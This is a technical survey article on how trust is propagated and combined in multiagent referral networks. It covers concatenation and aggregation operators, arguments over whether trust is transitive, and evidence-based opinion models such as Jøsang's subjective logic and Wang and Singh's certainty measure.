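# Trust propagation through referral networks: how chained and independent reports are combined

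## Referral networks and the two operations on trust

Trust propagation means computing how much one agent should trust another it has never dealt with, using reports from the agents that connect them. An agent may be a person, a firm, or a program acting for either. Researchers study trust propagation in multiagent systems and electronic commerce, where buyers and sellers are often strangers and no single body can vouch for all of them. Most methods use two operations. Concatenation discounts a report according to how much the listener trusts whoever passed it on. Aggregation merges reports that arrive by separate paths.

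For example, a software agent, A, has to book a carrier to ship a crate for its owner. Carrier P offers a good price, but A has never used it. A knows two other agents, B and C, neither of which has used P. However, B knows D, which has shipped with P many times, and C knows E, which has shipped with P twice. A asks B and C about P, they refer it to D and E, and D and E each send A a report on P. A then has to combine these two reports, from agents it has never dealt with, into one judgement about P.

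### Roles, edges and paths

A is the asking agent and P is the provider. D and E are witnesses, which report their direct experience with P. B and C are referrers, which pass on a report or point to another agent. These roles depend on the question. If A asked about another carrier, D might have no experience to report and could only refer A to another agent.

Hang, Wang and Singh (2008), in *Operators for Propagating Trust and their Evaluation in Social Networks*, model such a system as a weighted directed graph. Each agent is a vertex, and each direct trust relationship is an edge from the trusting agent to the trusted one, weighted by the degree of trust. The edges are directed because A may trust B while B does not trust A. A path is a sequence of connected edges, such as A → B → D → P. The case above has six edges, but the one A needs, from A to P, is missing. *Trust Networks on the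 Semantic Web* describes the task as inferring the weight of a missing edge from the rest of the graph.

The edges stand for two kinds of trust, functional and referral. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, explains the difference with a car repair. Alice needs a mechanic and asks Bob, who knows of none but trusts Claire to know one, and Claire recommends Eric. Claire has functional trust in Eric, meaning she expects him to do the job well himself. Alice's trust in Bob and Bob's trust in Claire are referral trust, which concerns only whether someone's recommendations are reliable. Under Jøsang's rule, a chain is valid only if its last edge is functional and every earlier edge is referral. In the shipping case, the edges from D and E to P are functional and the other four are referral. B's own skill at moving crates doesn't matter to A's question, so long as B is a good judge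 of who knows about carriers.

An agent can hold both kinds of trust in the same party. If Claire thinks Eric is both a good mechanic and a good source of advice about other mechanics, Jøsang draws two separate edges from Claire to Eric. A chain ends at its first functional edge. Jøsang concedes that practical systems may have to drop the distinction because the data to support it are often missing. The rest of this section assumes that trust can pass down a chain, though whether it can is a separate question.

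### Why agents ask one another

An alternative is a central rating service, but Yu and Singh (2002), in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, use eBay to show its problems. At the time, each party to an eBay auction received a rating of +1, 0 or −1, and a seller's reputation was the sum of their ratings over the preceding six months. Yu and Singh cite findings by Paul Resnick and colleagues that ratings were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated, which suggests that users returned favours and retaliated. Users also can't tell from the total which ratings to believe, and the total covers only what happened on one site.

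Yu and Singh (2002) point out in *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management* that a certificate can establish at most that some other party has issued credentials to an agent. With a certificate, A may know who the carrier is, but that gives A no reason to think the crate will arrive.

Yolum and Singh (2005), in *Engineering Self-Organizing Referral Networks for Trustworthy Service Selection*, have a more basic objection. Providers generally keep the workings of their services private, so an outsider has little to inspect, and consumers want different things, so no outsider can judge the result for everyone. This seems right for services where needs vary a lot. It is weaker where customers mostly agree on what counts as good, as they presumably do about whether crates should arrive intact. Wang and Singh (2006), in *Trust Representation and Aggregation in a Distributed Agent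 System*, add that central systems scale badly and have a single point of failure. The scaling objection is the weaker of the two, since the same paper names eBay as one of the most successful examples.

The referral approach instead gives an answer that depends on who is asking. Jøsang distinguishes reputation systems, which produce one public score for each party, from trust systems, which produce a score from the standpoint of the agent that will rely on it. Two agents with different acquaintances can reach different values for the same carrier without either being mistaken.

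### How a referral search finds witnesses

Agent-based referral is older than the trust literature. Yolum and Singh trace it to MINDS, a 1984 system in which computers holding different sets of documents helped one another find the right one. Yu and Singh turned the idea to reputation. In their 2002 design each agent has a set of acquaintances and treats a few of them as neighbours, the ones it will contact and will name to others. When A wants to know about P, the search runs as follows:

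1. A checks whether P is already an acquaintance. If so, A relies on its own experience and the search ends.
2. Otherwise A queries its neighbours about P.
3. A neighbour that has dealt with P returns its rating. A neighbour that has not may return referrals, which are the names of agents that could know more.
4. A decides which of these agents to query, and step 3 repeats with them.

B gives A D's name rather than forwarding the question, and A asks D directly, so A controls the search throughout. A chain of referrals succeeds when it returns a rating. It fails when it reaches an agent that offers neither a rating nor a referral, or when it reaches a length limit, which Yu and Singh set at six because shorter chains are more likely to be fruitful and accurate. A records the referrals in a directed graph that Yu and Singh call a TrustNet. Their algorithm skips any referral to an agent that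 A has already visited, so if C had also named D, the second referral would not have appeared in the graph.

Yu and Singh let an agent report only its local belief about a party, which comes from direct dealings, and not its total belief, which also takes in the testimony of others. Without some such rule, A and B could each come to trust P because the other does.

A also needs to know how far to trust the agents it meets while following referrals. In the simulations of Hang, Wang and Singh, in *An Adaptive Probabilistic Trust Model and its Evaluation*, when B refers A to D, it also gives A a value for how much it trusts D. A can learn how far to trust its own neighbours from results. Yolum and Singh have each agent keep two estimates for every acquaintance: expertise, the quality of its services, and sociability, the quality of its referrals. These closely resemble functional and referral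 trust. A good answer raises the expertise estimate of the agent that gave it and the sociability estimate of the agents whose referrals led there, and a bad answer lowers them.

How well a referral network works depends on how individual agents give referrals and choose neighbours. Yolum and Singh simulated 400 agents, of which 5% to 25% were providers, with referral chains of at most three steps. When agents were very selective about whom they would name, consumers often could not get the referrals they needed to find good answers. When agents named all their neighbours, consumers found good answers but had to contact many agents. If consumers kept only the best providers as neighbours, and there were more providers than places to fill, the network drifted to a state in which no consumer had another consumer as a neighbour. Referrals then stopped, because providers in this model give none.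 If consumers chose neighbours only for their sociability, the network could split into separate pieces, leaving some consumers with no route to some providers.

Any trust value A computes for P depends on which reports the search found, because the two operations can use only those reports. If A's neighbours all deal in one part of the market, the result describes P as agents in that part have experienced it.

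### The two operations and the general recipe

Once the search has succeeded and A holds the six-edge graph, A can combine the trust along a path by concatenation, written ⊗. This operation takes A's trust in B and B's trust in the next party, and returns the trust A should have in that party based on B's report. Trust normally weakens along the path. In Jøsang's formulation, Alice's derived trust in Eric can be at most as strong as Claire's.

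Aggregation, written ⊕, combines two trust values about the same party, obtained through different paths, into one. Aggregation can increase trust. Jøsang and Bhuiyan's *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic* gives the example of Alice, who asks Bob about a mechanic and then asks Claire for a second opinion. If both recommend the mechanic, Alice should trust him more than if she had asked only Bob. If they disagree, the operation has to determine how the conflict affects her trust.

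Wang and Singh define both operations as functions that take two labels and return a label of the same type. A label is whatever the method writes on an edge: a single number between 0 and 1 in the simplest systems, or a small record of belief and uncertainty, or of good and bad experiences, in others. Because the output has the same form as the inputs, the result of one step can serve as the input to the next. The whole calculation then needs only one rule. Suppose that A has neighbours B₁ to Bₘ, that A's trust in them is M₁ to Mₘ, and that their own trust in the provider is M₁′ to Mₘ′. A's trust in the provider is

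M = (M₁ ⊗ M₁′) ⊕ (M₂ ⊗ M₂′) ⊕ … ⊕ (Mₘ ⊗ Mₘ′)

The rule discounts each neighbour's trust value for the provider by the trust in that neighbour, then merges the results. If a neighbour has no value for the provider yet, the rule calculates one in the same way from that neighbour's own neighbours, and so on until it reaches the witnesses, whose values come from experience.

In the crate example, the calculation starts with the witnesses, D and E. D has a value for P from its many shipments. Discounting this value by B's trust in D gives the value B would hold for P, and discounting E's value by C's trust in E gives the value C would hold. A then discounts B's value by its trust in B and C's value by its trust in C, and aggregates the results. This takes four concatenations, one for each discount, and one aggregation. The trust network must contain no loops, because otherwise the calculation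 could go around a loop without ever reaching a witness.

The order of calculation should not affect the result. Concatenation should therefore be associative, so that on the path A → B → D → P it does not matter whether A first computes its trust in D or B first computes its trust in P. Aggregation should be associative and commutative, so that A can merge the reports in any order. Otherwise, a provider's standing could depend on which witness replied first.

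The value at B is an intermediate result that A can compute alone once it has D's first-hand rating of P and B's trust in D. The rule is therefore compatible with Yu and Singh, who forbid B from forming a view of P from D's report and handing it to A, although the rule as written seems to have B do this. Jøsang recommends that Alice receive Claire's recommendation unaltered rather than an opinion Bob has derived from it.

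### Where the recipe comes from

Yu and Singh (2003) acknowledge in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management* that their earlier method assumed witnesses were honest and aggregated every available rating. Agents followed chains of referrals to reach a witness, then gave its testimony full weight however unreliable the chain, so the method used aggregation but not concatenation.

The pairing of the two operations comes from Richardson, Agrawal and Domingos (2003), in *Trust Management for the Semantic Web*. The Semantic Web was a plan for a web of machine-readable statements that anyone could publish, and the paper gives a method for computing how much a user should believe a given statement. Each user states a degree of trust, from 0 to 1, in a small number of others, and some users state a degree of belief in the statement itself. The method lists every path from the user to someone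 with a stated belief, applies a concatenation function to the trusts along each path and the belief at its end, and combines the results with an aggregation function. The scheme is a path algebra, meaning a pair of operations for computing with the labels on a graph's paths. Richardson and colleagues borrowed it from database research on transitive closure, the problem of finding everything reachable by following links repeatedly. They left the choice of functions open. Concatenation could be multiplication or the minimum, and aggregation could be addition or the maximum. They used a single number per pair of users to represent both functional and referral trust.

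Listing every path is impractical in a large network because the number of paths can grow exponentially. Richardson and colleagues gave conditions under which users can avoid listing them. Besides the ordering conditions above, concatenation must distribute over aggregation, meaning that discounting a merged report gives the same result as merging the discounted reports. Each user can then start from their own belief and repeatedly recompute it from their neighbours' current values until the values stop changing. On a network without loops, this gives the same result as listing every path.

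Wang and Singh adopted the two operations but applied them in a narrower setting. They object that Richardson and colleagues apply the algebra to the whole network, which suits autonomous agents poorly because connections keep changing and some agents may not cooperate. The objection is partly fair, but the iterative version needs only neighbours' values and can run without a central server, though it relies on everyone along the way to keep computing and to report honestly. Wang and Singh instead build a network for one question at a time, rooted at the asking agent and ending at the witnesses for one provider. They leave open how the agent finds those witnesses. They describe their operators as intuitively obvious and similar to what others had used, and claim novelty for the exact definitions and their properties.

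Wang and Singh deliberately depart from Richardson and colleagues by arguing that concatenation should not distribute over aggregation, since two witnesses from one referrer should count for less than two from separate referrers. This makes no difference in the shipping case, because the two paths to P share no referrer. If B had named both D and E, A could get one value for the carrier by working back from the witnesses and a different one by listing the paths one by one. Wang and Singh's method works back from the witnesses.

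## When trust carries over through a referrer

The calculation so far has assumed that trust can pass down a chain: A trusts B, B trusts P, so A trusts P to some degree. In the shortest case B has shipped crates with P itself and recommends it to A, and longer chains repeat the same step. Written out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. A trusts B to judge carriers well and to report on them honestly.
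2. B trusts P to carry the kind of crate A wants to send, for reasons that also hold for A.
3. B tells A that it trusts P.

The short version blurs the first two premises, because it doesn't mention what anyone trusts anyone to do, and it omits the third.

### Good workers and good judges

Hang and colleagues give a case where the first premise fails. Alice trusts Bob as an IT specialist and Bob trusts Charlie as a plumber, but Alice may have no reason to think that Bob can tell a good plumber from a bad one.

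It is harder to spot the problem when the jobs match. Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi discuss this in "Trust and Transitivity", a paper in AAMAS's *Trust in Agent Societies* (2010), the proceedings of a workshop at a conference on software agents. John trusts Mary to organise scientific meetings, and Mary trusts Peter to organise them. Mary has two jobs in this chain, organising meetings and rating organisers, and John may have seen her do only the first. A skilled organiser is probably a better judge of organisers than most people, but Falcone and Castelfranchi treat this as an assumption that John has to make. They conclude that A may trust P with a task if:

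1. A trusts B with the task.
2. B trusts P with the same task.
3. A believes that B trusts P with it.
4. A and B require the same degree of trust before they rely on anyone.
5. A believes that if B is good at the task, B is also good at judging others at it.

The fourth condition is needed because B may be reckless. If B trusts anyone it rates above 0.55, it will trust P at a rating of 0.6, but a cautious A that requires 0.8 should not. If B reports the 0.6 instead of only saying that it trusts P, A can apply its own threshold and no longer needs this condition. A also doesn't need the fifth condition if it has evidence about B's past recommendations, since that is direct evidence of referral trust.

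Even so, the five conditions do not guarantee that A's trust in P will clear the threshold. Falcone and Castelfranchi infer that it will, but they give no rule for how A's doubts about B reduce that trust. Suppose the threshold is 0.55, A rates B's judgement at 0.6 and B rates P at 0.6. If A multiplies the two ratings, it gets 0.36, which is below the threshold.

### Reasons that apply only to the referrer

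B can be a good judge and still mislead A, because P may treat them differently. Falcone and Castelfranchi separate a provider's competence from its willingness. Competence is fairly stable between customers, while willingness often depends on the relationship. P may take care of B's crates because B is a friend or because P owes B a favour. If P works only for money, A can expect the same service for the same price. P may also work harder because B relies on it, and B may be counting on that extra effort, which A might not get.

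Christianson (2013) gives an example in *Living in an Impossible World*. Bob trusts Carol to service his car, and Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage. Bob honestly recommends Carol, who has always done excellent work for him. But Carol does such good work for Bob because she would like to go out with him, so Alice gets a worse deal.

B may also have reasons for using P that have little to do with P's quality. Christianson distinguishes trusting someone from believing them trustworthy, since people also trust because they have no choice or because an insurer will cover the loss. An uninsured A should not copy the trust of an insured B. This changes if B agrees to cover A's losses, as in Trust*, a variant Christianson mentions in which the parties underwrite one another and trust is transitive.

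Delegation causes a similar problem. Suppose Mary organises a meeting for John and gives Peter the registration desk. She may be ready to step in if Peter falls short. If John later hires Peter directly, he loses that backup, so Falcone and Castelfranchi require John to believe that he could make up for Peter's shortcomings as well as Mary could.

Finally, A and B may want different things. If B ships books and A ships glass, B's praise for P may be sincere and well founded but of little use to A. Jøsang points out that a reputation system using ratings that depend on taste would normally treat differences in taste as differences in the provider's reliability.

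### The security argument against transitivity

The best-known argument against transitivity comes from computer security, where people worry that trust will spread too easily. In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) use "unintensional transitivity" for situations in which B can add to A's trust assumptions without A's explicit consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge. They argue that nobody needs to accept it, and that people confuse trust with other notions that are transitive. Christianson later gave reliance as an example. If Alice relies on Bob and Bob relies on Carol, Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. But she need not be trusting anyone, because she may be able to check the work herself.

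Christianson illustrates the danger with certificate authorities, the bodies that vouch for which cryptographic key belongs to whom. Edwina wants George's key. Her local authority doesn't have it, so it turns to a central authority, which turns to George's local authority. To accept the key, Edwina has to assume that trust passes along all these links, up and down the hierarchy. Every client who reasons this way ends up trusting every authority in the hierarchy.

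Christianson also examines a tempting proof that trust is transitive. Alice trusts Bob about a statement X if, whenever she believes that Bob says X, she believes X. This follows from two kinds of trust:

- Honesty: if Alice believes that Bob says X, she believes that Bob believes X.
- Competence: if Alice believes that Bob believes X, she believes X.

Suppose Alice trusts both Bob's honesty and his competence, knows that he trusts Carol about X, and hears Carol say X. If Bob had heard Carol, he would believe X. Alice trusts his competence, so it seems she should believe X too. But this proof never uses Bob's honesty, so it would work equally well if he were a liar, which suggests something is wrong with it.

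Alice cannot assume that Carol's words mean the same to her as they do to Bob. In Christianson's counterexample, Carol holds the backup copy of Bob's key and faces a fatal power-down while Bob is offline. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string of characters. Bob knows this message means that Carol has destroyed the key, but if Alice reasons by transitivity, she will believe that the string is the key. Bob has not betrayed Alice's trust, because he hasn't told her anything.

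This is a good argument against inferring trust from the bare fact that B trusts someone, but it is much weaker against referral networks, where B speaks to A and A does the calculation itself. The two sides also define trust differently. To Christianson, trusting someone means being open to harm from them, whereas Jøsang, Marsh and Pope, in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, define trust as a belief about reliability. Under their definition, A can estimate P's reliability and is not exposed to harm until it books the crate. However, the garage case still counts against referral networks, since Bob gave Alice an honest recommendation. Agents may also refuse to reveal whom they trust, and then A has no chain to work with.

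### Conditions for a valid referral

Jøsang and Pope (2005), in *Semantic Constraints for Trust Transitivity*, defended a conditional form of transitivity and set requirements for a valid trust network. Jøsang later explained the main conditions. Besides the rule that only a chain's last edge is functional, they are:

- B must actually recommend P to A.
- The purpose of the last edge must fall within the purpose of every earlier edge.

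If Alice trusts Bob to recommend car mechanics and Bob trusts Eric to change wheels, she can derive trust in Eric for changing wheels, but not for repairing engines. If she trusts Bob only to look after her child, his trust in Eric to fix cars gives her no reason to trust Eric.

These conditions handle the cases of the plumber, the skilled organiser who judges others badly, and the backup key, but not the garage. Alice trusted Bob to recommend garages, Bob trusted Carol to service cars, and Bob recommended Carol, so the chain is valid but the result is still bad. The same is true of B's books and A's glass unless the two agents define their purposes very narrowly.

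Hang and colleagues accept that trust doesn't always propagate, so they restrict their method to settings where the parties' needs are similar enough to justify relying on propagation, such as opinions about films. They also assume that providers can't deliberately change their behaviour to exploit particular customers. A hotel, for instance, can't install a fountain for one guest and remove it for the next. This assumption excludes the garage case, but also many ordinary markets, probably including freight, where a carrier can easily give its largest customers priority.

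Alternatively, A could rate B by how well B's recommendations turn out for A, as Yolum and Singh's agents do with their sociability estimates. B's rating would then fall if its needs differed from A's or if providers favoured B over A, though A might have to lose a few crates before the rating fell.

### Trust that depends on the route

Voorneveld and Laud (2026), in *Modal Logic for Distributed Trust*, add a condition about the route a claim takes. Their logic has one operator for what an agent believes and another for what one agent has claimed to another. Let X be the statement that P delivers crates intact, and take the original chain, in which B knows the witness D. The derivation runs:

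1. A believes: if B tells A that X, then X.
2. B tells A: if D tells B that X, then X.
3. So A believes: if B tells A that D told B that X, then X.

The conclusion covers only claims by D that arrive through B. It gives A no reason to believe what D says to A directly. In Yu and Singh's search, however, B supplies only a name, and A then questions D directly. For A to trust those answers, B would have to vouch for what D tells A, which is a stronger statement than vouching for what D tells B. The garage and the backup key both show how B could vouch for what D tells B but not for what D tells A.

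The derivation also requires A to accept B's own word about carriers, even though B may know nothing about them. Voorneveld and Laud warn that if each agent in a chain trusts the one before it about X, any of them can start claiming X and everyone further down will accept it. They call this an injected claim attack. Their remedy is for A to accept from B only that D is reliable about X and that D said X, and to ignore B's own assertions of X. This is only a partial remedy because A must still trust B to forward D's claim faithfully, so they also suggest checking with several sources or a shared authority.

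Voorneveld and Laud also count levels of trust. At order 0, A accepts an agent's claim about itself, such as which key it owns. At order 1, A accepts an agent's word about whom to trust at order 0, which is the trust people place in a certificate authority. Trusting a list of approved authorities requires order 2, and trusting a government that backs the list requires order 3. Jøsang instead uses a single kind of referral trust for chains of any length, so that the description doesn't grow with the chain. This is simpler, but it hides the fact that an authority that checks keys carefully may be bad at choosing other authorities. Voorneveld and Laud cite several incidents in which authorities wrongly gave others the power to issue certificates.

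The logic has no degrees of trust, so it can tell A whether a chain is acceptable but not how much to discount it.

### When A distrusts the referrer

When A trusts B, as assumed so far, B's low opinion of P carries over just as its high opinion does. Hang and colleagues note that A must trust B even for B's distrust of P to carry over. If A distrusts B, they argue, A should be uncertain about P whether B praises it or condemns it. The report gives A almost no information.

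The alternative is the rule that your enemy's enemy is your friend, so B's praise counts against P and its criticism counts in P's favour. Jøsang and colleagues define an operation for each view. Both represent an opinion as three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In their example, A strongly distrusts B, at (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and B strongly recommends something, at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If A takes its distrust to mean that B doesn't know the truth, the result is (0.08, 0.01, 0.91), which is almost entirely uncertainty. If A takes it to mean that B says the opposite of what it thinks, the result is (0.16, 0.65, 0.19), and A ends up fairly sure that the recommendation is wrong.

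Jøsang and colleagues advise using the second operation only when the situation makes it plausible, and doubt that it makes sense for chains of more than two edges, since your enemy's enemy's enemy may not be your enemy. The operation works only if B knows the truth and reliably states the opposite. B must also not know that A reverses its reports, because otherwise it could mislead A by telling the truth.

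Falcone and Castelfranchi object that Jøsang's approach considers whether a referrer is sincere but not whether it is competent to judge. The objection applies to the second operation but not to the first, which treats a distrusted referrer as ignorant. However, a single disbelief value for B does not record whether A doubts B's honesty or its competence, and only dishonesty could justify reversing a report. Uncertainty is therefore the safer default, because if B is merely incompetent and A reverses its report, A will hold a firm belief about P with no evidence behind it.

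## How a trust report is written down: evidence, belief and uncertainty

When A asks about carrier P, the witnesses D and E must put their experience into a form that A can discount and merge. The simplest form is one number, an estimate of the chance that P will deliver a crate intact. Suppose E has shipped two crates with P and both arrived safely, while D has shipped 98, of which 69 arrived safely and 29 did not. A standard rule turns r good and s bad experiences into the estimate (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), which gives 0.75 for E's record and 0.70 for D's. If A sees only these two numbers, E's report looks slightly better, and A can't tell that it rests on two shipments.

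Wang and Singh (2010), in *Evidence-Based Trust*, compare a record of 6 good and 2 bad experiences with one of 69 good and 29 bad. The rule gives 0.70 for both, but one more bad experience would lower the shorter record to 0.64 and the longer one only to 0.69. Wang (2009), in *Evidence-Based Trust in Distributed Agent Systems*, makes the same point by comparing one good service out of two with 100 out of 200.

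If A must book now and cares only about the chance of an intact crate, the two estimates of 0.70 are equally useful. The length of the record matters when A merges one report with another, or decides whether to look for more witnesses. People also seem to care how much evidence they have even when the chances are equal. Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, cites an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg with an urn of 90 balls, 30 of them red and the other 60 black or yellow in an unknown mix. Offered $100 for drawing red or $100 for drawing black, most people bet on red, although without further information the chance of either is one in three.

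### Where the estimate comes from

Let x be the chance that P delivers any one crate intact. Before hearing any reports, A has no reason to favour one value of x over another. A can draw this as a flat line at height 1 from 0 to 1. The area under the line between two values is the probability that x lies between them, so the total area is 1.

Then a witness reports r good and s bad experiences. If the chance of a good one is x, the probability of that particular run of results is x^r(1 − x)^s. Bayes' rule tells A to multiply the height of the line at each x by this amount, and then to rescale the curve so that its area is 1 again:

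f(x) = x^r(1 − x)^s / ∫₀¹ x^r(1 − x)^s dx

The resulting curve is a beta distribution. After one good experience, its height is proportional to x. The area under x from 0 to 1 is ½, so rescaling the area to 1 gives f(x) = 2x. The average value of x under this curve is 2/3, which matches the general formula for the average, (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), with r = 1 and s = 0. This formula is known as Laplace's rule of succession, and it works as if A had already seen one good and one bad experience before the witness spoke.

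The curve's standard deviation measures how widely the plausible values of x are spread, which the average doesn't show. It is about 0.14 for 6 good and 2 bad experiences and 0.05 for 69 good and 29 bad. The average can also differ from the peak of the curve, which is the most likely value. Jøsang works through a case of 7 good and 1 bad and calls the result, 0.8, the most likely value, but 0.8 is the average and the curve peaks at 7/8.

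A may know something about carriers in general. Jøsang accounts for this with a base rate a, the probability A would assign to a good outcome before seeing any evidence. The estimate becomes (r + 2a)/(r + s + 2), which is Laplace's rule when a = ½. If A believes that nine carriers in ten are reliable, then a = 0.9, and E's two good shipments give an estimate of 0.95 instead of 0.75.

In this model, every shipment has the same chance of going well, independently of the others. Wang and Singh accept this limit because they have in mind providers such as airlines, whose quality depends on slow-changing investments in aircraft and staff training. Each experience must also count as good or bad, although a witness can split one between the two. For ratings of one to five stars, they count five stars as (1, 0), four as (0.75, 0.25), three as (0.5, 0.5), and so on.

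### Opinions

The evidence pair (r, s) therefore contains the same information as the curve, and a witness could send just the pair. Many methods convert it into an opinion, which is convenient to discount. An opinion consists of the three numbers, adding up to 1, that earlier described A's view of a distrusted referrer. Belief b is the weight in favour of the proposition that P will perform well, disbelief d is the weight against it, and uncertainty u is the weight that the evidence leaves uncommitted. *Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) describes u as "vacuity of evidence". The idea of uncommitted weight comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which has its own rule for merging reports.

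Jøsang's map from evidence to opinion is

(b, d, u) = (r, s, 2)/(r + s + 2)

and its inverse is r = 2b/u and s = 2d/u. Six good and two bad experiences give (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and 69 good and 29 bad give (0.69, 0.29, 0.02). E's two good shipments give (0.5, 0, 0.5). An agent with no evidence holds (0, 0, 1).

Jøsang derives the map from the requirement that an opinion and its beta distribution should give the same estimate. The estimate from an opinion is b + au, so the base rate a sets how much of the uncertainty counts toward it. For 6 good and 2 bad it is 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.70, as before. Jøsang also requires b to rise with r, d to rise with s, and u to fall as either grows. The estimate is a weighted average of the observed success rate and the base rate, and u is the weight on the base rate. In the example, 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70.

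Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014), in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, object that one of the three numbers is redundant, since any two determine the third. They argue that an opinion amounts to an interval from b to 1 − d, whose ends are normally interpreted in Dempster–Shafer theory as lower and upper bounds on a probability. Jøsang rejects that interpretation, arguing that nobody can know the bounds for certain. He is right about opinions made from counts. After 6 good and 2 bad experiences, the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8, but only about half the area of the beta distribution lies in that range. The third number is redundant, but it does no harm and makes the formulas easier to read.

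### The constant in the map

Some papers use 1 in place of the 2 in Jøsang's map. With a general constant W, the opinion is (r, s, W)/(r + s + W), and the inverse is r = Wb/u and s = Wd/u. Jøsang calls W the non-informative prior weight. It is the number of experiences A needs before the evidence counts for as much as the base rate, since u = ½ when r + s = W. An agent with a lot at stake might choose a large W so that a few good reports would not persuade it.

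Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, argue that W is a free choice. They require four things of any map:

- The ratio of b to d equals the ratio of r to s.
- The three numbers add up to 1.
- With no evidence, u is 1.
- As the evidence grows without limit, u approaches 0.

They conclude that the map must be (r, s, W)/(r + s + W) for some positive W, and they describe W as a soft threshold on the amount of evidence. The four demands give no reason to prefer W = 2 to any other positive value.

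The choice of W still affects the estimate. With W = 1 and a base rate of ½, the estimate is (r + ½)/(r + s + 1), which gives 0.72 for 6 good and 2 bad shipments and 0.70 for 69 good and 29 bad. Agents that exchange opinions must also agree on W. If E sends (0.5, 0, 0.5) to mean two good shipments, an agent that assumes W = 1 will interpret it as one.

### Certainty as a change in the curve

Jøsang's uncertainty depends only on how many experiences there are. Wang holds that certainty, which is 1 − u, should meet two demands: at a fixed success rate it should rise with the amount of evidence, and for a fixed amount of evidence it should fall as the evidence becomes more mixed. Wang and Singh meet both by measuring certainty on the beta distribution itself:

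c = ½ ∫₀¹ |f(x) − 1| dx

The flat line at height 1 represents ignorance. Evidence raises the curve above this line for some values of x and lowers it below for others. The total area stays at 1, so the area gained above the line equals the area lost below it. The integral adds these two areas, and the ½ corrects for the double counting. Certainty is therefore the share of the area that the evidence has moved.

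Wang and Singh motivate the measure with a bin of 100 black and white balls. A knows only that at least 50 are white and at least 20 are black, so the chance of drawing white lies between 0.5 and 0.8. If A treats all values in that range as equally likely, the curve is a block of width 0.3 and height 3.33. The area above the line at height 1 is 0.3 × 2.33 = 0.7, which is the fraction of the balls whose colour A knows.

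When all the evidence points the same way, the integral has an exact solution. For r good experiences and no bad ones, f(x) = (r + 1)x^r. The curve crosses height 1 at x₀ = (r + 1)^(−1/r) and lies below the line to the left of that point. The area between the line and the curve from 0 to x₀ is x₀ − x₀^(r+1), which equals x₀(1 − x₀^r). Since x₀^r = 1/(r + 1), the certainty is

c(r, 0) = (r/(r + 1)) · (r + 1)^(−1/r)

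One good experience gives a certainty of ½ × ½ = 0.25, two give 0.38, ten give 0.72 and a hundred give 0.95. The same number of bad experiences gives the same certainty.

To make an opinion, Wang and Singh split the certainty in proportion to the evidence:

b = c · r/(r + s), d = c · s/(r + s), u = 1 − c

E's two good shipments become (0.38, 0, 0.62). In their 2006 paper, Wang and Singh split certainty by Laplace's rule, with b = c(r + 1)/(r + s + 2) and d = c(s + 1)/(r + s + 2). They later dropped this rule because a discounted report may amount to less than one experience, and then the added 1s outweigh the evidence. In one of their examples, a report of 8 good and 2 bad experiences from a source with little credibility is discounted to 0.429 good and 0.107 bad. The share of good experiences is still 0.8, but Laplace's rule would give 0.56.

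This map also satisfies all four of Škorić and colleagues' demands, if ignorance counts as zero certainty, but it does not have the form they derived. They show that b and d equal r and s divided by some quantity whose ratio to r + s approaches 1 as evidence accumulates. The gap in their proof is that they then take this quantity to be r + s plus a constant, although it could exceed r + s by an amount that grows slowly, such as the square root of r + s. To reach Jøsang's form they need a further demand, for instance that each new experience adds the same amount to the ratio of certainty to uncertainty. Their four demands therefore leave open the shape of the map as well as the constant, which they correctly describe as free.

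### Getting the evidence back

Any map between evidence and opinions has to be reversible, so that each opinion corresponds to exactly one evidence pair. Agents merge independent reports most easily as evidence, by adding up the good and bad experiences, while Wang and Singh find it easier to discount reports as opinions. Agents may therefore have to convert a report from one form to the other and back when it travels along a path and is then merged with another report. If several evidence pairs gave the same opinion, A couldn't tell how much weight a report deserved when adding it to the rest. A single estimate has this problem, since 0.70 could stand for 8 experiences or 98.

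No finite evidence pair gives an opinion with u = 0. Under Jøsang's map, (0.5, 0.5, 0) would require infinitely many good and infinitely many bad experiences, and merging it with any ordinary report would leave it unchanged. Škorić and colleagues therefore exclude such opinions. Jøsang doubts that they make sense, because no one can be absolutely certain about a real event.

Jøsang's map from evidence to belief can be reversed with one division. Wang and Singh prove that their map is reversible too, but they know of no formula for the inverse. The share of good evidence is easy to recover, since r/(r + s) = b/(b + d). For a fixed share, certainty always rises with the total amount of evidence. An agent can therefore find the total by binary search, comparing the certainty of each guess with the certainty in the report.

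Suppose A receives an opinion with d = 0 and a certainty of 0.535, and assumes that the total evidence is between 0 and 10. A can find the total by repeatedly halving this range. A total of 5 gives a certainty of 0.58, which is too high. Totals of 2.5 and 3.75 give 0.43 and 0.52, which are too low, and 4.375 gives 0.55, which is too high. The guesses converge on 4. For mixed evidence, each guess also requires a numerical estimate of the integral. Wang and Singh store a table of certainty values to speed this up, and stop when the range is narrower than 0.0001. If the total could be as high as 1,000, that takes 24 guesses. Converting one report takes little computation, but the work adds up in a network where agents convert many reports at every step.

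Under either map, rounding an opinion makes the number of experiences hard to recover when the record is long. If D rounds its opinion to (0.69, 0.29, 0.02), the true uncertainty could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.025, which under Jøsang's map corresponds to between 78 and 131 experiences.

### Should conflicting evidence lower certainty?

The two maps differ most when the evidence is mixed. Wang and Singh tabulate certainty for four experiences, using the constant 1 in Jøsang's map. Using 2 instead lowers Jøsang's certainty values, but they are still the same for every mix of the four experiences.

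| Good, bad | Jøsang, W = 1 | Jøsang, W = 2 | Wang and Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 1, 3 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 2, 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 5, 5 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 50, 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

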